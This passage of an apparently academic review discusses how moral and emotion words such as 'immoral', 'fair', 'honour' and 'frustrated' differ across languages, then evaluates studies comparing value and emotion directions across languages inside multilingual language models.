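The main reply is to "bite the bullet" and accept that the speakers don't disagree about what is right. They may still conflict over what to do, because one wants the surgeon to operate and the other doesn't, and readers may mistake this for a disagreement about one shared concept. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* describes two other ways to explain the intuition away: readers overlook details of the case, or their limited knowledge misleads them. The paper concludes that the original argument survives. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the intuition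 against a similar attempt to debunk it. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, rejects Boyd's kind of theory but thinks that this argument fails to refute it.

If Horgan and Timmons are right, a good/bad direction could represent one concept in every language, even where communities praise different acts. However, the usual methods don't isolate that concept, because they average stories written to illustrate good behaviour, and the particular acts in those stories become part of the direction. The culture-specific part of each direction would then contain moral opinions as well as meanings. Using bare words instead of stories may avoid some of this, although the words' activations presumably also reflect what people have called good in the training text. On the opposing view, the acts that people call good help determine what "good" means, so a stable difference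 in those acts could be a difference in the concept.

### Can outsiders use a thick term?

Thick terms are harder to match by role alone, because they also describe what they evaluate. Bernard Williams, who made the distinction between thick and thin terms well known in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), argued that facts guide how people apply thick terms, and that applying one usually gives someone a reason to act. For example, calling a man a coward makes a claim about his behaviour and gives others a reason not to rely on him.

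Williams thought that people who don't share the outlook behind a thick term may be unable to use it as their own. When a barrister asked Oscar Wilde in court whether a story was blasphemous, Wilde answered that the word was not one of his. He understood the question, but answering yes or no would have meant accepting a way of judging stories that he rejected. Similarly, an anthropologist with enough time and imagination can learn to predict what villagers will call honourable, but that doesn't mean she will start using the word in their sense herself.

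John McDowell also argued that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term can't be separated. Suppose people in some society call it honourable to repay a debt, shelter a stranger and answer an insult. Described without evaluation, these acts may share nothing from which an outsider could work out whether refusing a gift is also honourable. Insiders can extend the word to the new case because they understand what is admirable about the old ones. If that is right, no purely descriptive definition would pick out the same acts.

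Hare and Simon Blackburn held the opposing view, that a thick term splits into a description and an evaluation. On this view, "cruel" means roughly "causing suffering on purpose, or without caring about it", together with disapproval. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) tried to accommodate McDowell's point without giving up the split. In their analysis, the description may specify only a general type of feature, and the evaluation then determines which features of that type count. "Honourable" might mean that an act has some features related to reputation and obligation that make it good. An outsider who didn't know which features the villagers thought good would still get new cases wrong, even though the word's meaning combines only description and thin evaluation.

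If thick terms split in this way, an honour/disgrace direction could be roughly the sum of a good/bad direction and a descriptive remainder, and researchers could compare the remainders across languages. But this subtraction is no evidence that the view is correct, because one can split any vector into a part along good/bad and a part perpendicular to it. A better test would be whether the remainder helps predict which new acts native speakers call honourable.

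On Williams's view, the remainder may contain nothing useful. A direction from one language could still follow that language's use of "honour", as the anthropologist does, but a pooled direction would mix several outlooks and might fit none of them. Arabic, for example, has *sharaf*, which a person or family can gain through generosity or courage, and *ʿird*, which traditionally depends on the sexual conduct of a family's women and can only be kept or lost. If a translator listed both under "honour", the direction would average two concepts even before other languages were added.

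### What Chinese speakers call immoral

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) found that "immoral" doesn't translate easily into Chinese, even though it looks like a thin term and they had taken care over the translation. Dictionaries and official documents gave *bu daode*. When they asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong to translate "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode* and the other wrote a variant of it. Another 31 were given a choice between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all chose *bu daode*.

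In the first study, about 600 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Killing was among the ten most common answers in Canada and Australia, but Chinese students hardly ever mentioned it. Mainland students often mentioned uncivil behaviour, such as spitting in the street.

People may not have thought of killing, so the second study showed 480 new students the same 26 acts, drawn from the most common answers. For each act, the students chose between "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". Among the Beijing students, 70% called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of the Western students. Killing a person was called immoral by 42% of the Beijing students and 81% of the Western students.

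In the third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China sorted the same acts and rated, on six-point scales, how harmful and how uncivilised each was.

| | Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| How much more harmful "immoral" acts were than merely "wrong" ones | 1.65 | 0.36 |
| How much more uncivilised they were | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between an act's harmfulness and the share of people calling it immoral | 0.92 | 0.27 |
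| Correlation between its incivility and that share | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Chinese and American participants largely agreed on which acts were more harmful (their ratings correlated at 0.80), but the Chinese participants relied less on harm when deciding what to call *bu daode*.

The Beijing students' answers differ from the Moral Twin Earth case. Twin Earthlings disagree with us about what to do, but all the Beijing students who declined to call killing immoral still called it wrong. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students see murder as a legal matter and too extreme to be about morality. In the third study, participants on average put 13.6 of the 26 acts under "immoral" and 11.1 under "wrong", leaving only 1.3 that they didn't consider wrong at all. So people seem to have agreed fairly well about which acts were wrong but differed over which to call *bu daode* or "immoral". A difference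 in word meaning is therefore more likely than a difference in moral opinion.

One finding suggests that the words have a similar role despite this. Buchtel and colleagues cite work by Skitka and others in which people's sense of "moral conviction", using the same translation of "moral", predicted their support for social ostracism similarly in China and the United States. But they also point out that it would be strange if people in China ostracised a murderer less than someone who spits in the street. Nobody seems to have tested whether calling an act *bu daode* has the same consequences as calling it immoral.

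The Hong Kong results show that usage can vary within a written language. Hong Kong students answered in Chinese with the same word as Beijing students, *bu daode* ("immoral"), but their judgments were about halfway between those of the Beijing and Western students. The share of students calling an act immoral differed on average by 26 percentage points between the Beijing and Western students, 15 between Beijing and Hong Kong, and 14 between Hong Kong and the Western students. A single Chinese direction for *bu daode* would average over the difference between Beijing and Hong Kong.

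### Searching for a better translation

*Bu daode* might simply be the wrong translation of "immoral". Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) looked for a better one in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*. They first asked about 350 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list at least five behaviours. Some listed immoral behaviours and others uncultured ones (*bu wenming* in Chinese).

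In Chinese, the lists of immoral and uncultured behaviour were much the same. Seven of the top ten items matched, and being loud, littering and spitting were the top three on both lists. In English, only stealing appeared in both top tens. Americans' examples of uncultured behaviour included swearing, farting and picking one's nose, while 82% of those asked about immorality mentioned killing. Only one Chinese participant listed killing as *bu daode*. In Lithuanian, three of the top ten items matched, so a sharp distinction between immorality and bad manners isn't unique to English.

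Dranseika and colleagues then tried two other Chinese words. For *bu lunli*, which scholars often use for "unethical", people listed insults, fights, disrespect for parents and adultery. Only stealing and adultery were also in the American top ten for "immoral". The best match was *bu hefa*, which means "illegal". Its list shared four items with the American one (killing, stealing, cheating and rape), all in the top five of both lists.

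If translators matched value words only by the acts that speakers list, they would have to translate "immoral" as *bu hefa* ("illegal"). That translation can't be right, because English speakers can call a legal act immoral and an illegal act moral. Dranseika and colleagues mention Elizabeth Anscombe's argument that modern Western morality grew out of the idea of divine law, which could explain some of the overlap between the two words. But they don't accept *bu hefa* as a translation, and conclude that Chinese divides up norms differently from English.

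Chinese writers' own examples for a moral/immoral direction would therefore include a lot of littering and queue-jumping, while English writers' examples would include a lot of murder. As with *vergüenza*, stories translated from English would not show this difference. A right/wrong direction may be easier to share between the two languages, but even this is uncertain, because Buchtel and colleagues translated "wrong" with two expressions in their Chinese questionnaire, one meaning "mistaken" or "wrong" and the other "not good".

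### A Mongolian word made to translate "moral"

Mongolian had no equivalent of "moral" until the early Soviet period, when people coined *yos surtakhuun* to translate the European idea, which had reached them through Russian. *Yos* means custom, rule or the proper way of doing things, and covers matters such as how to enter a yurt and where to sit. *Surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught". Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked what the word had come to mean. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

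He asked 95 people, mostly students at the National University of Mongolia, to list behaviours. Of the 46 who listed moral ones, 41% mentioned respect, by far the most common answer. Of the 49 who listed immoral ones, 33% mentioned disrespect, 16% lying and 16% being a burden to others. Only two people mentioned killing. Even a word coined to express a foreign concept seems to have taken on much of the meaning of the older word it contains.

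This comparison warrants caution. The lists were short, with about three items each, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire. "Disrespect" is also broader than "killing" and may cover some of the same harms. A Mongolian friend of Berniūnas explained that lying is a way of disrespecting someone, so some answers could be specific cases of others.

Berniūnas concludes that "moral" is a culturally biased term that researchers shouldn't use in cross-cultural questionnaires. He also cites Edouard Machery's argument that if morality were a basic part of human thinking, every language would have a word for it, as every language has words for good and bad. Machery's argument is less convincing than Berniūnas's conclusion, because people can distinguish things they have no separate words for, as the Rarámuri seem to do with guilt and shame.

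Studies that avoid the word "moral" give mixed results. In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa counted Mongolians as moralising an act if they thought it wrong everywhere and whatever the authorities said. By this standard, Mongolians moralised violations in all five areas that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed, which include harm and fairness. Harm evidently matters morally to Mongolians even though it seldom appears in their lists. But *Moralization East and West*, which used a similar method in China, Lithuania and the United States, reports that Chinese participants moralised breaches of convention more often than Americans did, so the difference in China probably isn't only in the word for "moral".

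### Is fairness an English idea?

Anna Wierzbicka, who paraphrases words in simple meanings, thinks that "good" and "bad" have exact equivalents in every language but that "right", "wrong" and "fair" don't. In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), she calls fairness a "uniquely Anglo concept".

Her paraphrase of "that's not fair" starts from people who want to do things together. They know that they can do some kinds of things but not others, because those would be bad for the other people involved. When someone does one of the forbidden things, others can say "you can't do things like this". The rules needn't require equal shares. A father can be strict but fair to an only child if he keeps to his own rule about television after homework. "Fair" also differs from "just". A medieval king could be just because he judged his subjects from above, but calling him fair would be odd because he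 and they weren't following the same rules in a joint activity.

Other languages make these distinctions differently. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what is not *juste*, they mentioned cheating at games and unequal slices of cake, but also lying, stealing and breaking things. His English translator used "fair" for *juste*, although English speakers wouldn't normally call a lie unfair just because it is a lie. Wierzbicka's daughters, who grew up speaking Polish and English in Australia, used to complain *to nie fair*, borrowing the English word because they found no Polish equivalent.

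The linguist Mark Liberman examined the claim in *No word for fair?* (2009) after the economist Bart Wilson popularised it. He takes Wierzbicka's scholarship seriously but wants her arguments in a more testable form. He points out that "fair" also has several meanings, as in "a fair amount", so the several meanings of *juste* prove little. He also doubts her view that the modern idea comes largely from the Enlightenment, because he found "fair play" used outside literal games in a poem by Robert Henryson, who died around 1500.

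Native speakers who replied to Liberman disagreed. One Swedish speaker wrote that *rättvis* means exactly "fair". Another wrote that the noun *rättvisa* means "justice", and that the Swedish translator of John Rawls had to translate his phrase "justice as fairness" as "justice as reasonableness". A Slovene speaker offered *pošten* as a near-perfect equivalent, but added that Slovene children shout the English loanword anyway.

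James Surowiecki argued against Wilson that people can care about fairness without having a word for it. He cited the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. People in many countries turn down low offers. Wilson replied that average offers ranged from 26% to 48% of the money in different societies, so ideas of what is fair vary. But changing the rules of the game among Americans moved the average offer from 28% to 44%, which is nearly as wide a range. Liberman had seen no convincing evidence that language affects how people play.

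Wierzbicka makes a good case that many languages lack a single word with the same range of use as "fair", but a weaker case that their speakers lack the idea. The lack of an equivalent word is enough to cause problems for a fair/unfair direction built from translations. A direction built from the French *juste/injuste* would include some general wrongdoing. The German loanword *fair* is spelled the same as the English word, which could raise the cosine between the German and English directions whatever Germans mean by it.

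### Schwartz's circle of values

The best evidence that values have a shared structure comes from questionnaires that don't depend on finding a match for any single word. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values in 1992, including security, tradition, benevolence and achievement, and later divided them into 19. The values form a circle in which neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, serve compatible goals, while opposite values, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, tend to conflict.

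To test this, researchers ask people how important various goals are to them and correlate the answers within each country. They then map the items, placing strongly correlated ones close together, and check whether the values appear in the predicted order. As *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* explains, values near each other on the circle should be more positively correlated than distant ones. Like Thompson and colleagues' comparison of word neighbours, this method measures relationships within each language before comparing languages. Two countries can therefore have the same circle even if people in one care far more about tradition.

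The evidence mostly supports the circle. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012) tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries. The data supported the distinctions between the values and largely supported their predicted order. Schwartz and Cieciuch's *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2021) tested a questionnaire in 32 language versions on 53,472 people. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups.

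The wording of the items probably helped. Schwartz's earlier survey listed abstract values with a short explanation of each. The newer questionnaire uses short portraits of people, such as "It is important to him to form his views independently", and respondents rate how similar each person is to them. According to *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, the older survey had failed to reproduce the theory among Black South African students and Ugandan teachers, but a version with portraits succeeded in both groups. These results suggest that describing what someone cares about may work better across cultures than naming a value, which is a reason to build value directions from sentences rather than single words.

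Local researchers usually translate the items and check them by back-translation. Back-translation can miss differences in meaning, as it did with "shame", but the circle provides another check. If a translator turned an item about personal success into one about duty, answers to it would correlate with the wrong neighbours on the circle. A smaller change, such as from "fair" to *juste*, could easily go unnoticed.

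The finer distinctions between values are less well supported. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews studies of the 21-item questionnaire in the European Social Survey, in which researchers could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbouring ones. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025) notes that researchers have validated the theory in over 80 countries but that results from China remain inconsistent. Moreover, the circle describes what people care about, not what their words mean. Chinese and American respondents could both place honesty next to kindness and still disagree about whether spitting in the street is immoral.

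## Comparing directions and probes across languages inside models

Spanish speakers use *frustración* for a feeling closer to discouragement than English "frustration" is, but a language model trained mostly on English text may not have learned this difference. A direction built from Spanish words would then match the English one even though speakers mean different things. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such differences inside models. Some found nearly identical directions across languages and others found directions that barely overlap, and much of this disagreement comes from differences in their methods.

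### How far training pulls emotion words towards English

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) studied XLM-RoBERTa, a Meta model trained on text in about a hundred languages. They suspected that its training drew other languages towards English, because sources such as Wikipedia cover the same topics in many languages. Developers had also trained some later versions to give an English sentence and its translation the same position in the model's internal space.

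They machine-translated 271 English emotion words into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, putting each word into two short phrases such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful". In each language, they measured each emotion's distance from all the others. For each emotion, they correlated these distances with the corresponding distances in another language or model, then averaged the correlations over all 271 emotions. Like Thompson and colleagues' alignment measure, this measure uses only distances within a language.

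| | Correlation with English, separate model for each language | Correlation with English, shared multilingual model | Same language, separate model against shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

In the shared model, emotion words in the other three languages were arranged much more like the English ones than they were in single-language models. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotions to English, as the English-label hypothesis predicts. But the single-language models were also trained on different texts, which could explain some of the low correlations between them. The last column compares the shared and Spanish-only models on the same Spanish phrases, and their distances correlated at only 0.32. Either the shared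 model changed the Spanish arrangement, or the Spanish-only model's arrangement was unstable. Comparing two Spanish-only models would help distinguish these explanations.

Translating the phrases may also have introduced errors. For example, "I am joyful" became *soy alegre*, which describes someone who is cheerful by nature. A person who feels joyful right now would say *estoy alegre*.

Havaldar and colleagues also tested predictions about pride and shame. Psychologists have found that Americans accept pride more readily than Japanese people do, and shame less readily. "I am proud" should therefore be more pleasant and more aroused in English than in Japanese, and "I am ashamed" more unpleasant. They measured both sentences along valence and arousal axes that averaged English and Japanese words, so the axes were pooled directions. The English pride sentence was slightly more pleasant and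 the English shame sentence slightly more unpleasant, but the English pride sentence wasn't more aroused, and they called the result inconclusive. The valence differences are also weak evidence, because together they only mean that pride and shame were further apart in English, which could happen if the model distinguished Japanese sentences less sharply.

### Seven value concepts in sixteen languages

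Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, extended this work to values. They built directions for commonsense morality, deontology (acting according to duties), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They translated existing English datasets into 15 other languages with Google Translate, then averaged the difference in activations between paired positive and negative texts.

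The datasets for these concepts cover less than the concepts' names suggest. For fairness, the positive text goes against a stereotype and the negative text fits it, so a mother doing yardwork counts as fair and a mother cooking in the kitchen as unfair. This differs greatly from Wierzbicka's account of "fair" as keeping to the rules of a shared activity. For utilitarianism, the pairs contrast more and less pleasant experiences, such as getting free milkshakes and buying one, so that direction is close to valence.

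English and French directions for the same value had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.95 in three models of similar size. For different values, the average was 0.44 to 0.54. The directions therefore distinguish one value from another in both languages. Since even different values average about 0.5, a cosine of that size between two languages needn't mean that the concepts are the same.

The similarity of directions between languages depended heavily on how much of each language was in the model's training text. In Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, the English directions differed somewhat from those of the other languages, which were more alike. In BLOOMZ, which was trained on a more balanced mix, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each of which made up half a percent or less of the training text. Yet Tamil and Telugu, which are related, had very similar directions,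 and so did Swahili and Chichewa.

Across all pairs of languages, the correlation between shared ancestry and the similarity of the directions was only −0.17 to 0.23, depending on the model. It rose to between 0.36 and 0.78 when Xu and colleagues separated languages with plenty of training text from those with little. Similarity of syntax had correlations of 0.32 to 0.67, while geographic closeness correlated less and similarity of sounds hardly at all.

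Similar grammar and vocabulary, along with translation errors that related languages share, are a more likely explanation for this than related cultures having related values. Every language had the same sentences, translated from English, and no Tamil or Telugu speaker had chosen an example of fairness. Xu and colleagues don't claim that related values explain the result. They write that people from different cultures may interpret the same value differently, and they leave this for future research.

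One suggestion is to study culture-specific meanings by using an English direction to classify texts in another language and looking at where it fails. This could work if native speakers labelled the texts. With translated texts, the labels come from the English dataset, so a failure would show only that the model had processed the translation differently.

### The neighbours of "frustrated" and "proud"

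*Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Jennifer Ries, Nicholas Deas and Kathleen McKeown, 2026) compares English, French, Spanish and Mandarin using personal narratives written in each language. The narratives come from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, and in each one the writer names a feeling, as in "I feel uplifted". The study used the 200 most common emotion terms in each language, with up to 20 passages per term. The models were Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

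For each term, they recorded the activation of the term itself in every passage. They rescaled every dimension to have the same spread, because a few dimensions of a model's activations tend to have much larger values than the rest and can dominate a cosine. They then averaged each term's activations over the passages. This gives each term a position rather than a direction between opposites, and cosines between positions show which emotions the model treats as similar within a language.

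These were the five nearest neighbours of "frustrated" and its translations in Qwen3-8B:

| English *frustrated* | French *frustré* | Spanish *frustrado* |
|---|---|---|
| annoyed (0.74) | *vexé*, offended (0.54) | *desanimado*, discouraged (0.64) |
| irritated (0.72) | *énervé*, irritated (0.51) | *desesperado*, desperate (0.60) |
| upset (0.63) | *déçue*, disappointed (0.49) | *angustiado*, distressed (0.58) |
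| angry (0.63) | *désemparé*, helpless (0.49) | *molesto*, annoyed (0.56) |
| furious (0.62) | *furieux*, furious (0.49) | *decepcionado*, disappointed (0.56) |

In English, "angry" was among the five nearest neighbours of "frustrated" in all three models. In Spanish, the nearest neighbour was always "discouraged" or "distressed", and *enojado* (angry) was never in the top five, although it was one of the 200 terms. Ries and colleagues interpret this as consistent with Soriano and Ogarkova's study of speakers.

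The Spanish results fit this well, but the French ones are mixed. In every model, the nearest neighbours of *frustré* include the anger words *énervé* and *furieux* alongside words for disappointment, depression or helplessness. This mix may match speakers better than a list with no anger words would have. In the questionnaire data, "frustration" was closest to the main anger word in English, less close in French and least close in Spanish, and the models' neighbours roughly follow the same order.

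The evidence for pride is weaker. Ries and colleagues report that the neighbours of English "proud" are nearly all positive, while those of Mandarin *zihao* include negative terms. In Qwen3-8B, the only possibly negative neighbour of the Mandarin word is *jiao'ao*, which can mean either "proud" or "arrogant". The other four are words such as "honoured" and "glad". In Ministral, "ashamed" is a neighbour of the word for "proud" in both languages. Only Gemma shows a clear difference, with "ashamed" and "guilty" near the Mandarin word and no negative terms near the English one. Opposites tend to appear in similar sentences, so having "ashamed" nearby doesn't mean that Mandarin speakers think badly of pride.

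Because the passages differ between languages, some of these differences could come from the topics people wrote about. If many of the Spanish writers who felt *frustrado* described unemployment and many of the English writers described slow computers, the activations would reflect those topics. The situations in which people use a word are part of its meaning, so this effect is not purely an error. But 20 passages are a small sample, and in Qwen3-8B the third, fourth and fifth neighbours of *frustré* are tied at 0.49. Another 20 passages could easily change the order. Agreement among the three models doesn't rule out an effect of the particular passages, because all three were given the same ones.

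### Matching language families

Ries and colleagues also compared the models with the colexification networks that Jackson and colleagues built from word lists. They assigned their terms to the 24 concepts in those networks, so that "annoyed", "furious" and "irritated", for example, all counted as anger. They then tested whether terms from the same community in a language family's network had higher cosines than terms from different communities. They used the networks for Indo-European and for Sino-Tibetan, the family that includes Mandarin.

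English, French and Spanish fitted the Indo-European network better, relative to the Sino-Tibetan one, than Mandarin did. A permutation test, which measured how often randomly shuffled community labels produced a difference at least as large, gave p-values of 0.011 for Qwen3 and Gemma and 0.031 for Ministral.

This result is encouraging because the word lists and the models' activations are such different sources. Gaps and errors in the word lists would normally hide a match rather than create one. But the three p-values aren't independent confirmations, since the passages and the assignment of terms to concepts were the same each time. The measure is also relative, so Mandarin could fit the Indo-European network better than its own and still produce this result, as long as the difference in fit was smaller than for the European languages.

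Mandarin is also the only Sino-Tibetan language in the comparison, so the results can't show whether the difference comes from the language family, Mandarin itself or the websites the Mandarin passages came from. Adding a language such as Burmese or Tibetan would make the test much stronger. Xu and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because they found similar directions in related languages even though all the sentences were translations of the same English ones.

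### Do translations belong to the same group?

Ries and colleagues next put all 800 terms into one network and used an algorithm to divide it into communities. At first, the algorithm grouped the terms largely by language. In the middle layers, only 13 to 27% of translation pairs shared a community, compared with 5 to 10% expected by chance. They then estimated how much of the similarity between any two terms came from their languages alone, and subtracted it. After this correction, 61 to 81% of translation pairs shared a community, compared with 16 to 21% expected by chance.

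They present this as evidence that models encode language-specific relationships, but it seems to be better evidence of shared categories, and those categories are very broad. Five or six communities of equal size would give the chance level of 16 to 21%. In Qwen3-8B, one community contains "happy", "grateful" and "proud" with their translations, and another contains "angry", "frustrated" and "sad" with theirs. Communities this broad can't show a difference between English and Spanish frustration, because even anger and sadness are in the same one. A high share of pairs can therefore match even if the words differ in meaning.

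Another problem is how Ries and colleagues defined a translation pair. They counted two terms as a pair if the model itself translated both into the same English word. A model that translates two words identically has presumably given them similar activations, so the result is partly built into the test. The definition also excludes pairs that a bilingual speaker would accept but the model translates into two different English words.

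Havaldar and colleagues give the Chinese word *jusang* as the direct translation of "frustrated", while Ries and colleagues gloss it as "dejected". Whether *jusang* is paired with Spanish *frustrado* therefore depends on which English word the model chooses. This test cannot reveal whether English is a poor intermediary between Chinese and Spanish. Having bilingual speakers choose the pairs without going through English would avoid the problem.

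### Whose ratings are easiest to recover?

In the last part of their study, Ries and colleagues used probes to look for valence and arousal. Each probe took the activation of an emotion term in a passage and predicted the term's pleasantness or arousal score in a dictionary of ratings.

A probe with enough training data can succeed even when the information is hard to extract, so they used minimum description length probing to measure how quickly the probes learned. Suppose one person is sending a list of ratings to another, and both have the activations. The sender transmits the first batch in full, and both fit the same regression to it. For each later batch, the sender transmits only the corrections to the regression's predictions, and then both refit it. The whole message is shorter when the activations predict the ratings more easily, and its length gives a compression score.

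Valence was easier to recover than arousal in every model and language. Mandarin valence was about as easy to recover as French and Spanish valence in Qwen3 and Gemma, but harder in Ministral, which was probably trained on less Chinese text.

Then they replaced the ratings. The model translated each French, Spanish or Mandarin term into English, and the term received the average English rating of its translations. The activations still came from the original passages. The score for this test is:

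recovered = (C_translated − C_own) / (C_English − C_own)

Here C_own is the compression with the language's own ratings, C_translated is the compression with the English-derived ratings, and C_English is the compression for English terms with English ratings. For example, if these were 2, 3 and 4, the English-derived ratings would recover half the gap between that language and English. A negative score means the English-derived ratings did worse than the language's own.

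English-derived ratings were easier to recover for French and Spanish. For Mandarin, they made almost no difference in Ministral, but were harder to recover in Gemma's early and middle layers and generally harder in Qwen3. Ries and colleagues link the French and Spanish results to earlier evidence that multilingual models are centred on English. On this account, the model represents a Spanish word as about as pleasant as its English counterpart, even where Spanish speakers feel differently.

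The French result can't support this conclusion, because the French ratings didn't come from French speakers. They come from a project that produced emotion dictionaries for 91 languages, which Havaldar and colleagues criticise for relying on English ratings and assuming that translations have the same emotional tone. The comparison was therefore between English ratings and a machine-made set based on English. Ries and colleagues acknowledge that the French dictionary isn't a native one. The French valence ratings also barely vary, with a standard deviation of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for English. Differences that small may be mostly error, which would make them hard for any probe to learn.

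Spanish is a fairer test because Spanish speakers supplied the ratings, but the Spanish dictionary covers only 80% of the terms, compared with 98.5% for the English one. Averaging over several English translations may also have reduced errors in individual ratings. Any advantage for English-derived ratings could therefore arise because they are less noisy, rather than because the model represents Spanish emotions through English.

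Mandarin may have differed for several reasons. Qwen3 saw a lot of Chinese text, so it may have learned Chinese speakers' associations directly. But if English ratings helped whenever a model knew a language poorly, Mandarin should have gained in Ministral, and it didn't. Translation may also lose more meaning between Mandarin and English than between Spanish and English. A word like *jiao'ao* gets a high rating if the model translates it as "proud" and a low one if it chooses "arrogant", and neither translation is right for every passage.

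Most emotion words don't help decide between these accounts, because speakers of different languages rate them similarly. Words that speakers rate differently, such as "impressed" and Italian *impressionato*, are more informative. If a model's activations for *impressionato* predicted English speakers' ratings of "impressed" better than Italian speakers' ratings of *impressionato*, that would be good evidence that the model gives the Italian word the English meaning.

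### A universal emotional space?

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) reach a much more universalist conclusion in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. They describe emotional representations in language models as "structurally universal", meaning that models encode emotions similarly across languages and writing styles.

They started with synthetic text, in which neutral sentences are rewritten to express different emotions. From the activations they extracted the main dimensions along which the versions differ. The first looked like valence, with happiness and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other. They then used eight datasets of human-written text, including English tweets, Italian YouTube comments, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For each emotion, they calculated the cosine between the average activation in each dataset and the average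 activation in the synthetic text.

Average cosines ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 across versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral. Other languages did about as well as English. In the base version of Llama, for example, both averaged 0.84.

These cosines compare each dataset with the synthetic text, not one language with another, which can make languages look more alike than a direct comparison would. If Hindi anger and Italian anger each have a cosine of 0.84 with synthetic anger but differ from it in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other is 0.84² = 0.71. If they differ from it in opposite ways, it could be as low as 0.41.

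An average activation also contains whatever the texts have in common, which subtracting the average for an opposite concept would remove. Suppose the averages for two emotions share a part of length 2, which comes only from both being based on short written passages, and each has an unrelated emotional part of length 1. Their cosine would be 4/5 = 0.80, although the emotions have nothing in common. A cosine of 0.84 would be easier to interpret next to the cosine between Hindi anger and synthetic sadness, similar to how Xu and colleagues compared same-value pairs with different-value pairs.

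Reichman and colleagues also reported less favourable results. They checked whether the distances between texts were preserved from one dataset to another, and found substantial distortion in some models. Distortion was somewhat higher for Hindi and for the old German plays. In one version of OLMo, about half of the layers were badly distorted for English and other languages alike. Probes that used the synthetic text's dimensions identified the emotion in human-written text 39 to 47% of the time, which was better than chance.

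Reichman and colleagues accept that their claim is about the overall arrangement of emotions, not exact distances. This narrower claim is plausible and doesn't conflict with the results for "frustrated". Their datasets use categories such as anger, fear and sadness, so a Spanish tweet about frustration would have to go into one of them. If Spanish annotators put it under sadness and English annotators under anger, the averages for anger and sadness might hardly change.

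### Why the cosines range from 0.16 to 0.95

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), by Yousef Radwan and colleagues, reports cosines between valence directions of 0.47 for English and Spanish, 0.46 for Spanish and French, and only 0.16 for English and French. These figures are surprisingly low, because other kinds of evidence suggest that valence is the most widely shared part of emotion. It's hard to think of a cultural reason why English and French speakers would disagree about pleasantness so much more with each other than with Spanish speakers.

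Noise is probably a large part of the explanation. Radwan and colleagues wrote one story for each of nine emotions and had a model paraphrase each story 50 times. The paraphrases reduce the influence of wording, but all 50 anger stories are about a driver who cuts someone off in traffic. Xu and colleagues had between 409 and 18,254 pairs of texts for each value. If the true cosine between two languages were 0.90, and repeating the measurement within each language gave a cosine of 0.95, the observed cosine between the languages would be about 0.86. With a repeat cosine of 0.45, it would be about 0.41.

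Their method also doesn't specify which contrast to measure. It takes the line along which the nine emotions vary most (the first principal component) and turns it so that joy is at the positive end. Across 14 models, this line accounted for only 41 to 58% of the variation between the emotions. If the translated stories for fear and anger were slightly more vivid in French than in English, the French line could tilt towards arousal. Difference in means avoids this because the researcher decides which texts belong at each end.

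The similarity between directions also depends on the layer. Xu and colleagues found that directions from different languages were most alike in a model's middle layers and less alike near the input and output, where the model processes the words of a particular language. Radwan and colleagues used the second-to-last layer. The cosine between their valence directions at the input and at the final layer was 0.29, so changing the layer can alter a direction more than changing from English to Spanish did. Reichman and colleagues averaged their cosines over all layers, as did Laurent and colleagues for their lexicon directions.

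Two directions with a low cosine similarity can still work for the same task. Radwan and colleagues translated their stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian and used the resulting directions to sort English film reviews into positive and negative. With Qwen3-4B, the directions performed no better than chance. With mT0, a smaller model designed for many languages, they did better than the direction built from English stories. The problem was the model, but someone who had tested only Qwen3-4B might have concluded that Japanese speakers have a different idea of what is pleasant.

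Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, show how two measures can give different impressions of the same data. They looked for neurons that respond to particular emotions in models that listen to speech. When they picked the most selective 0.5% of neurons in each of eight languages, most pairs of languages shared less than 10% of them. But when they compared the rankings of all the neurons, the correlation between languages was mostly 0.10 to 0.25 in two of the models and reached about 0.6 in another. Small changes in a ranking can replace most of the neurons at the top, so the first measure exaggerates the difference between languages.

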